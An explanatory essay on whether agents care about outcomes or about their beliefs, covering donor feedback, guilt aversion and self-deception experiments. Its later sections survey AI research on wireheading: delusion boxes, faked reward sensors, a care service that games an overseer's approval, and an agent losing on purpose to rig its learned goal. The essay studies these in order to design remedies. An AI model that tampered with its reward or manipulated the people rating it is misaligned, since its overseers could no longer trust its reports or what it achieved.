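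Niehaus's first proposition is that more feedback after the decision never makes the altruist better off. For a given gift, better feedback leaves fewer possibilities open, so the most pleasing one he can still believe can't be more pleasing than it would have been with less feedback. The feedback also comes too late to improve the gift. An altruist who expects less feedback can also choose a different gift if that suits him better, which can only add to his advantage.

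According to the second proposition, which concerns news before the decision, the altruist does best, for any given later feedback, if he learns in advance exactly what he will learn anyway. If his advance information is less informative than the later feedback, he gains from having more of it, and if it is already more informative, he would gain from having less. Hearing news early can only help him choose if it would reach him later anyway, because he could not have kept any hope that it destroys. But if he would never otherwise have heard it, the news doesn't improve any forecast he cares about and may spoil a pleasant belief. Don would pay up to 18 for an evaluation of the programme if its results were going to reach him later, and up to 42 to avoid it if they were not. If he is unsure whether they will reach him, he wants the evaluation only if the chance that they will is above 0.7.

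Full feedback also restores an ordinary concern for outcomes. If Don is certain to learn θ, his evidence will leave only one possible value, so the most pleasing possibility is the truth and v̄ equals v. A donor who cared about Ben's actual outcome would expect the figures in the right-hand column, 10 without advance news and 28 with it, whatever he heard afterwards.

Don would find it hard to notice his own optimism, because he correctly forecasts how often he will receive bad news and is wrong only about what he never observes. With an even chance of feedback, for example, he starts with a probability of 0.7 that the programme works. He then receives bad news 30 per cent of the time and is otherwise certain that it works, so his later beliefs average 0.7, matching his starting belief as a Bayesian's should. An outsider could detect his optimism only with independent evidence about the programme.

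The limit on optimism is very loose, because a one-in-a-million possibility is as easy to believe as a likely one. If Ana were like Don, a bad-sounding call wouldn't worry her at all, because healthy men sometimes sound bad. Niehaus acknowledges that his limit is an extreme version of the general idea that less plausible beliefs are harder to hold. If the limit were gradual, weak evidence would also constrain Don, and he would have reason to avoid some of that too.

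The theory implies that what a charity should tell donors depends on what they want to believe. A donor who wants Ben to be well off will happily assume that the programme works, which makes him give more, and that Ben isn't very poor, which makes him give less. To raise money from him, a charity should therefore publicise Ben's poverty and keep quiet about whether its programme works. Donors who want to have made a difference are already inclined to believe both that the need is great and that the programme works, so the charity does best by telling them nothing. Donors who want to avoid guilt hope that their money would have done little good, and they give more when the charity proves otherwise.

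Even the beneficiary may prefer the donor to remain ignorant. Suppose Don has a fixed sum to spend on either farm animals or bednets for Ben. The animals have a 0.05 chance of being worth 100 to Ben and are otherwise worth 20. The bednets have a 0.1 chance of being worth 60 and are otherwise worth 10. Don buys animals because he can believe they are worth 100. Ben's average gain is then 24. If a study shows that the animals are worth only 20, Don will switch to bednets and believe they are worth 60, though they are worth 15 on average. A study that reveals the animals' true value lowers Ben's average gain to about 19. The study would help Ben if the bednets were likely to be worth 60, though Niehaus notes that a disillusioned donor may also give less.

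### Can a donor want what he will never experience?

In the 2017 version, Niehaus also argued that the theory had to be right about some donors. If a thief takes your donation for hungry children and you never find out, you feel the same warm glow as if the children had eaten. So he wrote that your preferences "cannot literally have been over children's outcomes", which lie far outside your experience. In the 2020 version, he dropped this claim and noted only that standard models ignore the fact that a giver may never experience the outcomes.

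He was right to drop it. The example shows that your pleasure depends on your beliefs, but his conclusion also requires that people can prefer only what affects their pleasure, which is the point in dispute. What a desire is about differs from what causes pleasure. A cheerful letter from her sick father pleases Ana, but her desire is about his health. A donor who wanted the children to eat would naturally say, on learning of the theft, that even while he was enjoying the glow he had not got what he wanted.

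Part of the trouble is that "utility" has two meanings. In expected utility theory it only represents a ranking of outcomes, which can include ones that a person will never observe. For Bentham it was pleasure and pain, which a person has to feel. A donor needs to experience the children's meals, or at least think about them, to get utility from them in Bentham's sense, but not in the first sense.

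Niehaus's argument would also rule out wanting one's own future feelings. When Don decides to give, the children have not yet eaten, and he has not yet felt the glow that will come from thinking that they have. Both the meals and the glow can influence his decision only through what he now believes about them. If that means he can't want the meals, then he can't want the glow either. But if he can want a feeling that he only expects to have, there seems to be no reason why he can't want meals that he only expects the children to have.

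Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, made a related point in his sermons of 1726, in reply to people who held that everyone acts only for their own pleasure. Butler argued that our particular appetites are for external things, and that we get pleasure from those things because we already have an appetite for them. Otherwise we would enjoy swallowing a stone as much as eating food. Similarly, if Don had no concern for hungry children, the thought of their eating wouldn't please him. So his warm glow requires a concern for the children and can't fully explain that concern.

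Butler's argument has limits. Some pleasures, such as an unexpected smell of baking, need no prior desire. Molnar and Loewenstein suggest that evolution made certain beliefs pleasant, such as the belief that others think well of us, because people who enjoy such a belief will try to make it true. If so, the pleasure could come before any attempt to make the belief true. Even if Don's glow grew out of concern for children, he may have found that he likes it and now give mainly for that reason. Butler shows that a donor can want the children to eat, and that his pleasure is some evidence that he does, but he doesn't show which motive leads to a particular gift.

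Which motive it is can be investigated, and experiments on how donors respond to feedback are a natural place to look. But avoiding news after a gift is weak evidence that a donor doesn't care about the outcome. Once the money has gone, the news can't help him do anything for Ben, so even a slight dislike of disappointment is enough to make him avoid it. Avoiding news before a gift is more telling. Let λ be the weight that a donor gives to what he will believe, and 1 − λ the weight he gives to what happens. If he will hear nothing after giving, an advance evaluation of the programme is worth

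18(1 − λ) − 42λ

to him. This is positive when λ is below 0.3. A donor with a weight of 0.2 would ask for the evaluation beforehand and ignore all reports afterwards, although Ben's actual outcome accounts for most of what he cares about.

### Caring about what someone else expects

Sometimes the hidden variable is itself a belief. Suppose Ana's father is ill, and she knows it. A visit would be worth 60 to him, and he puts the probability that she will come at e. He therefore expects 60e on average, and if she stays away he is let down by that amount. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*, developed a theory of players who dislike letting others down, which economists call guilt aversion. If Ana cares only about her own trouble and her guilt, and weights the let-down equally with her trouble, her utility is

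−30 if she visits, and −60e if she stays away.

She should visit if e is above 0.5, but she can't observe e and has to estimate what her father expects. If she thinks e is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, her expected utility is −36 if she stays away and −30 if she visits, so she will visit. If she could find out e, she would stay away when it was 0.3, and her expected utility would rise to −24. Knowing his expectation is therefore worth 6 to her.

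Asking him is risky, however, because "Are you expecting me?" may make him expect her. Ana also has a reason to lower her father's hopes in advance, perhaps by complaining about the price of flights. If she lowered e to 0.1, she would lose only 6 by staying at home. A daughter who wanted her father to be well would gain nothing from this, because he would be just as ill and alone.

This kind of guilt depends on her father's belief, not her own. If he was counting on her, she has let him down whether or not she ever learns of it, so if she wants not to let him down, she cares about the state. Someone who only wants to avoid feeling guilty cares about the estimate instead, and will avoid asking what he was hoping for. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also consider people who want to avoid blame. A daughter who wants this cares whether her father thinks she meant to let him down, and she can stay at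 home untroubled if he believes that her flight was cancelled.

Molnar and Loewenstein give an example in which blame seems to matter more than the let-down. You have sprained your ankle and would like a lift to work. Your colleague knows about the sprain, but you don't know that she knows, so she won't seem unkind if she doesn't offer. If she dislikes blame, your ignorance excuses her even if you were hoping for a lift, whereas if she disliked letting you down, it would excuse her only to the extent that it meant you weren't expecting one. Wälde (2016) reviews economists' work on emotions, including guilt, and finds that most of it is still far from how psychologists study them. Formulas like Ana's are therefore more useful for distinguishing what a guilty person might care about than for describing what guilt is like.

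## When can an agent raise its estimate without improving the state?

Ana can't visit her father because no flights are running, but her brother phones him every day. She asks her brother to write to her once a month about a call on which their father sounded fine, and to leave out the other calls. Then she forgets that she asked. Even if their father is sick, he will sound fine on one call in five, so her brother will almost always have such a call to describe.

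Ana reads each letter as a report of an ordinary call. Her father is 4.5 times as likely to sound fine if he is well as if he is ill (0.9 against 0.2), so each letter multiplies her odds that he is well by 4.5. Her probability rises from 0.70 to 0.91 after one letter, 0.98 after two and 0.995 after three. When she makes the request, she can foresee this rise, but she can also see that the letters will do nothing for her father, so her estimate that day is still 0.70.

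Neither number is a mistake. One is what Ana now thinks of her father's prospects under the plan, and the other is a correct forecast of what she will come to think. As before, a is what Ana does now and e is the evidence she will have later. Let q(e) be the probability her later self will then give to his being well. Her forecast of her later estimate is

Σₑ P(e | a) q(e).

Her present estimate, P(well | a), is the average of P(well | e, a) over the same evidence, so her forecast exceeds her present estimate by

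Σₑ P(e | a) [q(e) − P(well | e, a)].

This gap is zero if Ana's later self will draw the same conclusion from each piece of evidence as Ana would draw today, knowing her own plan. Honest inquiry meets this condition, so it can't raise her expected estimate. Ana's tampering opens a gap because her request changes the evidence and her forgetting stops her later self from allowing for the change. If she remembered the request, she would know that a cheerful letter was coming whether her father was well or ill, and her estimate would stay at 0.7.

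| Plan | Present estimate that he is well | Expected later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Phone him | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hire a carer, and remember it | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ask for good news only, and forget it | 0.70 | 0.995 |
| Do both, and forget only the request | 0.90 | 0.999 |

The carer was worth 20 both to a daughter who wanted her father to be well and to one who wanted only to believe it. Once tampering is possible, the two disagree, because the request is worth nothing to the first daughter and 29.5 to the second. After the second daughter makes the request, the carer is worth only about 0.3 to her, because three cheerful letters have already given her nearly all the confidence she could have. So tampering competes with helping her father and also removes most of her reason to help him.

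It can hurt the father too. If flights resume and Ana relies on the letters instead of her own phone calls, she will stay home however ill he is and lose the 5.1 that a call was worth to her.

People often judge a plan by asking whether they will be pleased with how things turn out. This is a good shortcut when they will learn the true outcome, because the two columns of the table then match. It fails for plans that change how they learn the outcome.

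### Acting to get a good sign

Ana had to forget her request for it to work. An experiment with cold water suggests that forgetting isn't always necessary. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes the cover story. After the first dip, the students heard that people are born with one of two kinds of heart, that one kind brings a shorter life and worse health, and that the effect of exercise on tolerance for cold shows which kind a person has. Some heard that a bad heart increases tolerance, and others heard the opposite. All the students then spent a minute on an exercise bicycle and put an arm back in the water.

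Most of the students changed their tolerance in the direction associated with a long life. Exercise alone can't explain this, because the two groups moved in opposite directions. Nothing the students did in the water could change the hearts they were born with. Tversky told the Stanford University News Service that it isn't rational to think a good examination result could by itself affect one's health.

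Some students may have assumed they were healthy, expected the change that a healthy heart would produce, and felt the cold accordingly, without any wish for good news. But expectation probably doesn't explain the whole result, because a significant minority later admitted that they had tried to influence it. Those who admitted this were pessimistic about their hearts, so they got no comfort from the good sign they had produced. The sample was small, though, and the experiment is better evidence that people try to produce good signs than of how often they do it.

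Suppose half of all people have a healthy heart, and that without special effort tolerance rises in 80 per cent of them and in 20 per cent of the rest. A student whose tolerance rises by itself can raise his probability of a healthy heart from 0.5 to 0.8. If a student grits his teeth, his tolerance would rise with either heart, so the rise is not evidence about his heart. If he overlooks the effort and counts the rise as evidence, his estimate is 0.3 too high, just as Ana's is too high when she overlooks her request.

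### What two decision theories recommend

Philosophers disagree about whether an act is ever worth doing because it is a good sign. According to evidential decision theory, a person should choose the act that would be the best news. She evaluates each act by weighting its possible outcomes by their probabilities given that she does it. According to causal decision theory, she should consider only what the act would bring about, so she uses the same probabilities for facts she can't influence, whichever act she is evaluating.

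Say a healthy heart is worth 100 to the student, and the pain of holding on in the water is worth −5. If he applies the population figures to himself, the evidential value of holding on is 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75 and that of pulling out early is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so evidential theory seems to recommend holding on. The causal values are 45 for holding on and 50 for pulling out early, because his heart is healthy with probability 0.5 either way.

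Its defenders reply that the student shouldn't apply the population figures to himself. He can notice that he is tempted to hold on because he wants good news, and people with bad hearts want good news just as much. Once he knows he is tempted, holding on is no evidence of a healthy heart, so his probability of having one is 0.5 whether or not he holds on, and both theories tell him to pull out. This reply assumes that he knows his own motives, which the students who didn't realise they were trying did not.

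Neither theory supports Ana's request to her brother, because asking for good news neither makes her father healthy nor indicates that he is. If she asks because she has privately begun to fear the worst, her asking is a bad sign, which counts against the plan under evidential theory. Acting for good news therefore differs from tampering. Someone who follows evidential theory wants the state to be good and estimates it using everything she knows, including what she is doing, whereas someone who tampers relies on her later self knowing less.

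Causal and evidential theory agree when a person cares about what he will believe. Holding on affects the student's later belief about his heart, though not the heart itself. If he will later take the rise at face value, and being certain of a healthy heart is worth 100 to him, causal theory gives 75 for holding on and 20 for pulling out. The earlier evidential calculation gave the same figures for a student who cared about his heart. So we can't tell from the cold-water result whether the students reasoned badly about their health or well about their peace of mind.

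Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment presents a harder case. They gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide an election. Only the first theory let a student take her own vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too. Her vote had the same causal effect under both, but more of the students given the first theory said they would vote. Knowing one's motive doesn't remove the evidence in this case, because the like-minded people share the motive. If a student finds herself persuaded to vote, she has some reason to think they will be persuaded too. Evidential theory can therefore treat this as a reason to vote, which causal theory rejects.

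### Self-signalling

How can someone try to produce a sign and then be reassured by it? Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec answered in 1995 with a model called self-signalling, which splits a person into a part that chooses actions and a part that interprets them. The model applies to a characteristic θ that matters to the person, that introspection can't reach and that actions may reveal. If θ₀ is its actual value, the total utility of doing x is

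V(x, θ₀) = u(x, θ₀) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x).

The first term is the ordinary utility of the outcome. In the second, v(θ) is how pleasant it would be to discover that the characteristic has the value θ, and p(θ | x) is the probability the interpreting part assigns to θ after seeing the action. The weight on this "diagnostic" utility is λ. In the cold-water case, the first term is the pain and the second is relief or worry about one's heart.

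Mijović-Prelec and Prelec extend the model to beliefs. They distinguish a deep belief, which drives what a person does, from the belief she states and the belief she experiences after stating it. Their example is a doctoral student who announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year, after about six years with nothing to show for it. When a friend laughed and told her that she would never finish, she threw her sherry in his face. Perhaps her announcement had convinced her, or perhaps it hadn't and she resented him for making her look at what she already knew.

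The model allows the interpreting part to follow either of two rules. Under the face-value rule, it ignores the motive for good news. It assumes that the student said she would finish because she believes it, and she feels reassured. Under the rational rule, it allows for the motive in full, and the boast reassures her little or not at all. She may still have to boast to avoid hearing herself admit that she won't finish. If she always says that she will, she learns nothing from saying so, but she would fully believe the admission.

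They tested the model on 85 Princeton students who couldn't read Korean. Each student sorted 100 Korean characters into "male-like" and "female-like", and earned two cents for every answer that matched the majority opinion of an earlier group. In a second round, the characters came back in a new order. The student had to guess which kind each character would be before seeing it, then classify it again once it appeared. The guesses could only be right by chance. A student who guessed "male" and then saw a character that looked female could admit the bad guess or decide that the character looked male after all. Deciding that it looked male didn't make the guess any more accurate, and would probably lose her money on the classification. Some students could win a $40 bonus for accurate classifications, and others for accurate guesses.

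| Share of trials in which students changed their first classification | Bonus for classifications | Bonus for guesses |
|---|---|---|
| To agree with the guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| To disagree with the guess | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Difference | 6.6 points | 14.8 points |

If the students had merely been inconsistent, the two kinds of change should have been about equally common. A guess might also affect what a person sees next, even without any wish, which could explain some difference in both groups. This effect doesn't so easily explain why the difference more than doubled when the bonus depended on the guesses, unless the bonus also made people keep their guesses more firmly in mind.

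The model also gives a strange result for people who are fully aware of their own self-deception. Let a be what a correct guess is worth to a student and c what a correct classification is worth. Suppose she guessed "male" but is sure that the character is female. If she always backs her guesses, backing this one leaves her with a probability of 0.5 that it was right, while contradicting it would lower that probability to 0. Backing it costs her c and preserves 0.5λa, so she does it whenever λ is greater than 2c/a. Yet over many trials her average confidence is no higher than an honest student's. The honest student is certain she was right after half her guesses and certain she was wrong after the other half, which also averages 0.5, and she loses no money on classifications. The self-aware student would do better if she could commit herself to honesty, but after each wrong guess she has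 the same incentive to back it.

In the experiment, students who deceived themselves a moderate amount were the most confident. The researchers take these to be the students who didn't notice they were doing it. Tampering can raise the estimate without improving the state only under the face-value rule, which requires some ignorance of oneself. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, suggest that people can have this ignorance, and so deceive themselves, when a situation is imprecise enough for them to treat something they did as something they merely observed.

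Researchers disagree about whether this counts as self-deception. Mele (1998) argues in *Real Self-Deception* against modelling self-deception on one person deceiving another. On his reading of the cold-water experiment, the students' wish for a healthy heart led them both to try to shift their tolerance and to believe that they weren't trying, but they need not have intended to deceive themselves. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that a mere bias in reading evidence isn't enough here, because something in the student must register his natural tolerance in order to depart from it. Their objection is a good reason to posit two processes, but it doesn't show that either intends to mislead the other.

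### The delusion box

Artificial agents can have the same problem even without human psychology. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward along with its observations and learns to act in ways that get as much reward as possible. Its designers intend the reward to indicate that the program is doing its task, but a capable enough program might find a way to produce the reward directly. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through a wire.

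Ring and Orseau studied this question in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) using an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between an agent and the rest of its environment, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with any other. They asked how four idealised agents would use the box, and gave arguments but not full proofs for their answers.

The reinforcement learner sets the box to give the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes full reward if no box exists. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds if r̄ is one half. An agent whose goal is to make certain observations sets the box to produce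 them. An agent scored on how well it predicts its next observation sets the box to produce monotonous observations, which are easy to predict.

The agent built to gain knowledge is the only one that doesn't consistently use the box. It scores by ruling out hypotheses about its environment, and it learns little from observations it wrote itself. Its goal is close to a concern for accuracy, so it would have no preference about what it found out.

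Unlike Ana, the reinforcement learner need not believe anything false. It can know that the box is producing its reward and that the task remains undone. Ring and Orseau point out that it keeps its ability to reason and to receive other information, whereas the agents that pursue goals or predictions have to blind themselves. They add that if the environment can also alter the agent's program, a reinforcement learner with a box behaves, under reasonable conditions, like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Its reward is already at the maximum, so it only has to keep it there.

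### Computing utility from a model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) looked for a remedy in how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, based on a model of the world he has inferred from observations. He cares about their happiness and wants to know how they are, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong.

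His agents work in the same two steps. They first learn a model q of the environment from their history h of actions and observations. They then calculate utility over the hidden states z in the model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z).

Because h includes actions, an agent that has switched on a delusion box has a record of doing so, and gives the faked observations no weight as evidence about z. Similarly, Ana's letters would not change her mind if she remembered her request. Hibbard's design removes the gap between the forecast and the present estimate by ensuring that the agent's later calculation includes what it did.

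He supports the design with two examples instead of a general proof. In one, three on-off variables follow a nearly regular pattern, with a 1 per cent chance of disruption at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It could overwrite its observations, but then it would lose track of the pattern after the next disruption and match less often, so it leaves them alone. In the other example, the agent predicts a variable it can observe. It scores 0.875 on average if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it overwrites what it sees.

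Both agents care about fit, so they need the information that the box would destroy. An agent that wanted the dogs to be happy but could do nothing for them would have no reason to use the box, since faked observations can't raise its estimate. It would also have no reason to avoid the box. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent that has learned the model no longer needs to observe. His design therefore removes the incentive to tamper, but an agent will want to keep observing only if it has a use for what it observes.

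The design has two difficulties. First, the designer must describe what the agent should care about before the agent has learned its model. A description such as "John Smith is healthy" must later be matched to something in that model, and there may be no match or several. Second, the model must be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on the design, points out that an inaccurate model can cause worse problems than wireheading, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

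### Whose judgement of the plan counts?

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski compares several designs for artificial agents. A standard reinforcement learner chooses the plan that it predicts will lead to the highest reported reward. An "observation-utility" agent uses its current evaluation procedure to score the future it expects from each plan. It also scores plans to change the procedure this way, so changing it brings no benefit. Ana does the same when she uses her present judgment to evaluate a plan to make herself credulous.

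This solves what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading, but it doesn't protect the inputs to the evaluation. Suppose engineers train a program to recognise successful bridge-building from camera images, and an agent uses it to score plans. A plan to play a film of bridge-building in front of the camera will score well, even by the present procedure. The engineers can label such tricks as failures in the training examples, but they can't anticipate every trick. Ana would make the same mistake if she judged plans by applying today's standards to the letters she expected to get instead of to her father.

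The engineers might instead have the program score the agent's model of the physical world, as in Hibbard's design. The film then fails because no bridge exists. But people have to label the training examples, and "situations that people labelled as bridge-building in these examples" fits the labels at least as well as "bridge-building" does. More labelled examples can't separate the two. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. For that, the agent would have to explain its model in terms people can understand.

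What he calls the hard problem arises when an agent's evaluation depends on how much a person likes the result, because agents can usually manipulate that. Manipulation may not require forgetting if the person sees only part of what happens. Suppose Ana hires an automated service to look after her father, and it learns from her ratings. She sees him only on a weekly video call and approves if he looks fine. The service can look after him properly all week, which raises his chance of being well from 0.7 to 0.9, or do nothing until just before the call and then give him a shave and a strong coffee.

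| What the service does | Chance that he is well | Chance that Ana approves |
|---|---|---|
| Cares for him all week | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Prepares him for the call | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The 0.83 comes from the chances that he sounds fine when well and when ill, as on the phone, and the 0.95 is an assumption about the effect of shaves and coffee. A service that learns from approval will end up giving him coffee, whether or not anything in it represents the idea of misleading Ana. She would rate it differently if she could see the whole week. More information helps only if it lets her tell the two services apart, and a second video call wouldn't do that because the service would give him coffee for that one too.

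### Learning the goal from a reward

A utility function is safer than a reward but harder to write down. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to get that safety while still using rewards. Their agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximize that function. Their chess example shows that this isn't enough to prevent tampering.

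Suppose the agent thinks its designers are twice as likely to want it to avoid losing as to want it to lose. A neutral position is worth 0 under both hypotheses, and a loss is worth −1 under the first and 1 under the second. The agent can lose on purpose and also set its reward sensor to always read 1. A reward of 1 after a loss makes sense only if the designers wanted a loss, so the agent will end up certain that they did and will value the loss at 1. The plan scores higher than the neutral position because the agent has arranged its evidence so that it will learn an easier goal.

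Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may consider. The agent can predict the reward in any situation either from what the sensor will show or from its beliefs about the true utility function. An action is permissible only if the two predictions agree in every situation it might lead to. After a loss, the agent's beliefs imply a reward of 1 with probability one-third, but a sensor fixed at 1 will show 1 for certain, so the agent may not fix the sensor. Losing without fixing the sensor has an expected value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

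They prove that, for permissible actions, the average of the agent's later beliefs about the goal equals its present belief, and the agent values an action by how good the resulting state is according to its present beliefs about the goal. The rule doesn't require a list of forbidden tricks. It would exclude Ana's request to her brother because she is almost certain the letters would be cheerful, while her beliefs about her father imply only a 69 per cent chance that an ordinary call will be. In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose to fake its reward, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only honest options.

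Everitt and Hutter explain that if the agent instead acted on its present beliefs about the goal, without the restriction, it would have a reason to avoid learning when planning over many steps. It would expect its later self, having learned more, to pursue a somewhat different goal, and it would judge that a loss by its present beliefs. Their result covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires initial beliefs about the goal that match the agent's predictions of honest rewards, and how to build these in a realistic case is an open question. Removing the incentive to tamper also doesn't prevent the agent from tampering by accident, or prevent someone else from tampering.

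### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives general conditions for a process that learns a goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever a parent advises. Success as a banker brings a reward of 10, and success as a doctor, which is harder, brings 1. The child can ask only one parent.

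Suppose the parents have agreed on an answer, and the child thinks the two answers are equally likely. Asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable, because the goal depends only on the environment, not on whom the child asks. Now suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". Her choice of whom to ask determines her career, and she will ask her mother. The process is riggable, meaning her actions can shift the goal she should expect to end up with.

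A riggable process can lead an agent to do things that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whichever career follows. The child will still ask her, to get 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1, yet asking the father would have been better by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. In a simulation, an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" avoided asking either. It stayed undecided and went straight for the banker's money, which scored 4.9 by its mixed standard and −0.1 by the goal it knew it would have learned. Niehaus's donor avoids an evaluation of his charity for a similar reason.

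A process can also be unriggable but influenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child's expected goal is an even mixture whichever parent she asks, so she can't push it in either direction. But the parents may disagree, and then her choice of parent decides what she should be, so no prior fact settles it. Everitt and Hutter's condition on averages has the same form as unriggability, and Armstrong and colleagues show that a process can meet such a condition and still give the agent a reason to influence it. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a program plays white or black in a game, and the program will be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its own side loses instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half in either case, so the process is unriggable. The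 program will still make the switch, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

They also prove that, with a wide enough range of possible environments, one can replace any unriggable process with an uninfluenceable one that has the same expected goal, and so leads to the same best behaviour. If the behaviour was perverse before the replacement, as in the chess case, it will be just as perverse afterwards, so an agent that can't influence what it learns may still learn the wrong thing.

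Their method for making a process uninfluenceable is to define the agent's goal by something it can't affect. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note in an hour's time can write the note itself. If it is told to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing the note. Ana could similarly ask what her brother would have told her if she had never made her request, since no instruction to him can change that answer.

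An agent has to be able to estimate the answer to such a question, and its designers have to define the question exactly, including what counts as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to get the definition right the first time, unless they keep a way to correct the agent's goal later, which the agent could exploit.

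## Do people care how others are, or what they believe about it?

Psychologists and economists have tested whether helpers want others to be well or only want to believe that they are. They have told some helpers that they will never hear how the other person fared, let people choose whether to learn a result, and arranged for someone else to help if the participant doesn't. These tests are weaker than offering a helper a cure for a stranger and then making him forget the offer, which nobody can do.

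### What each concern predicts

Suppose a sick stranger will recover with probability 0.8 if Don, the donor in Niehaus's example, helps her, and with probability 0.4 if he doesn't. Helping costs him 30. If he wants her to recover and values her recovery at 100, helping is worth 40 to him, so he will help even if he never hears of her again. If he wants only to believe that she has recovered, he will also help, provided he remembers what he did and updates honestly, because he will then put her chances at 0.8 instead of 0.4 for the rest of his life.

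Some helpers need to hear the result. If Don wants only the pleasure of learning that she is better, without feedback he would be paying 30 for nothing. He would also have no reason to pay without feedback if he deceives himself in the way Niehaus describes, by believing the most pleasing thing his evidence allows. He could keep his 30 and believe that she recovered without his help.

Now suppose a neighbour will help her if Don doesn't. Her chance of recovery is 0.8 either way, so Don has no reason to help unless he wants to be the one who helps.

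| What Don wants | Helps if he will hear nothing? | Wants news once it is too late to do more? | Helps if a neighbour otherwise would? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her recovery | Yes | Indifferent | No |
| To believe, on honest evidence, that she has recovered | Yes | Depends on how his utility curves | No |
| The pleasure of hearing that she has recovered | No | Yes, if good news is likely enough | No |
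| To have helped her himself | Yes | Indifferent | Yes |

Whether Don cares about fit or wishes for her recovery, he would help if she needed it and would have no use for news afterwards. Caring about accuracy would give him a reason to ask for news, but no reason to help.

The top two rows differ only in how Don values news, and only if his utility is a curved function of probability. So an experiment that only withholds feedback can't show whether people care about how others are or about their own honest estimates of it.

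### Helping without feedback

Much of this research is about empathic concern, the tender feeling people often have for someone in need. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article for general readers, describes it as feeling for the other person, rather than feeling what that person feels. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) discusses the hypothesis that this emotion gives people the ultimate goal of benefiting the person in need. Skeptics point out that helping also benefits the helper, since it can relieve his own distress, spare him blame or guilt, and bring him rewards.

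To test these explanations, researchers change the situation so that helping is no longer the best way to get one of the benefits. If people who feel empathy still help, that benefit wasn't their ultimate goal. In-Mind compares this to someone who stays interested after the grades are in, which shows that he wasn't after a better grade.

One possible reward is the pleasure of seeing the other person improve. In 1989 Smith, Keating and Stotland proposed the empathic-joy hypothesis, which holds that people who feel empathy help in order to share this pleasure, and tested it by varying whether helpers expected feedback. Batson and colleagues (1991) then ran three experiments, reported in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis*. In the first, they led participants to feel either little or much empathy for a young woman in need and gave them a chance to help her. They told some participants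 that they would hear about her improvement if they helped, and others that they would not. If people with high empathy help for the joy of hearing good news, they should help less when they expect no news, but the results did not follow this pattern.

This is good evidence against the idea that empathy works only through the pleasure of hearing a good result. It also counts against the self-deception Niehaus describes, at least for a helper who wants to believe that the woman is well, because with no feedback he could believe that even if he didn't help. A self-deceiving helper who wants to believe that he has made a difference would still need to help. The experiment also can't rule out that participants cared about their honest estimate of how the woman was doing, because those who heard nothing afterwards would still remember helping and could think better of her prospects.

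In the other two experiments, Batson and colleagues told each participant that a needy person had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of improving, then offered an update on that person's condition. The table gives the value of a fully reliable update to people with different concerns who can do nothing more to help. In the first row, good news brings one unit of pleasure and bad news one unit of disappointment. In the next two rows, q is the probability they assign to the needy person having improved.

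| What the person wants | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pleasure of good news | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| To believe that the other is better, with utility √q | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| To believe that the other is better, with utility q² | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| An accurate estimate | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| That the other is better | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If people want the pleasure of good news, their interest in the update should rise steadily with the odds that the news will be good. The choices of people with high empathy did not fit this empathic-joy hypothesis in either experiment. Batson and colleagues consider the results of all three experiments consistent with altruism. For the choices about updates, this requires also assuming that people who care how someone is doing want to know. That assumption is natural, but wanting someone to be better is not in itself a reason to ask for news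 one can't use, as the last row shows.

The rows for q² and for accuracy are identical, and would be for any other news, because in both cases the value of a signal is the variance of the probability the person will have after seeing it. So a curious person and one who finds near-certainty especially comforting will pay the same for any given piece of news. We can tell them apart only by finding out which answer they hope for.

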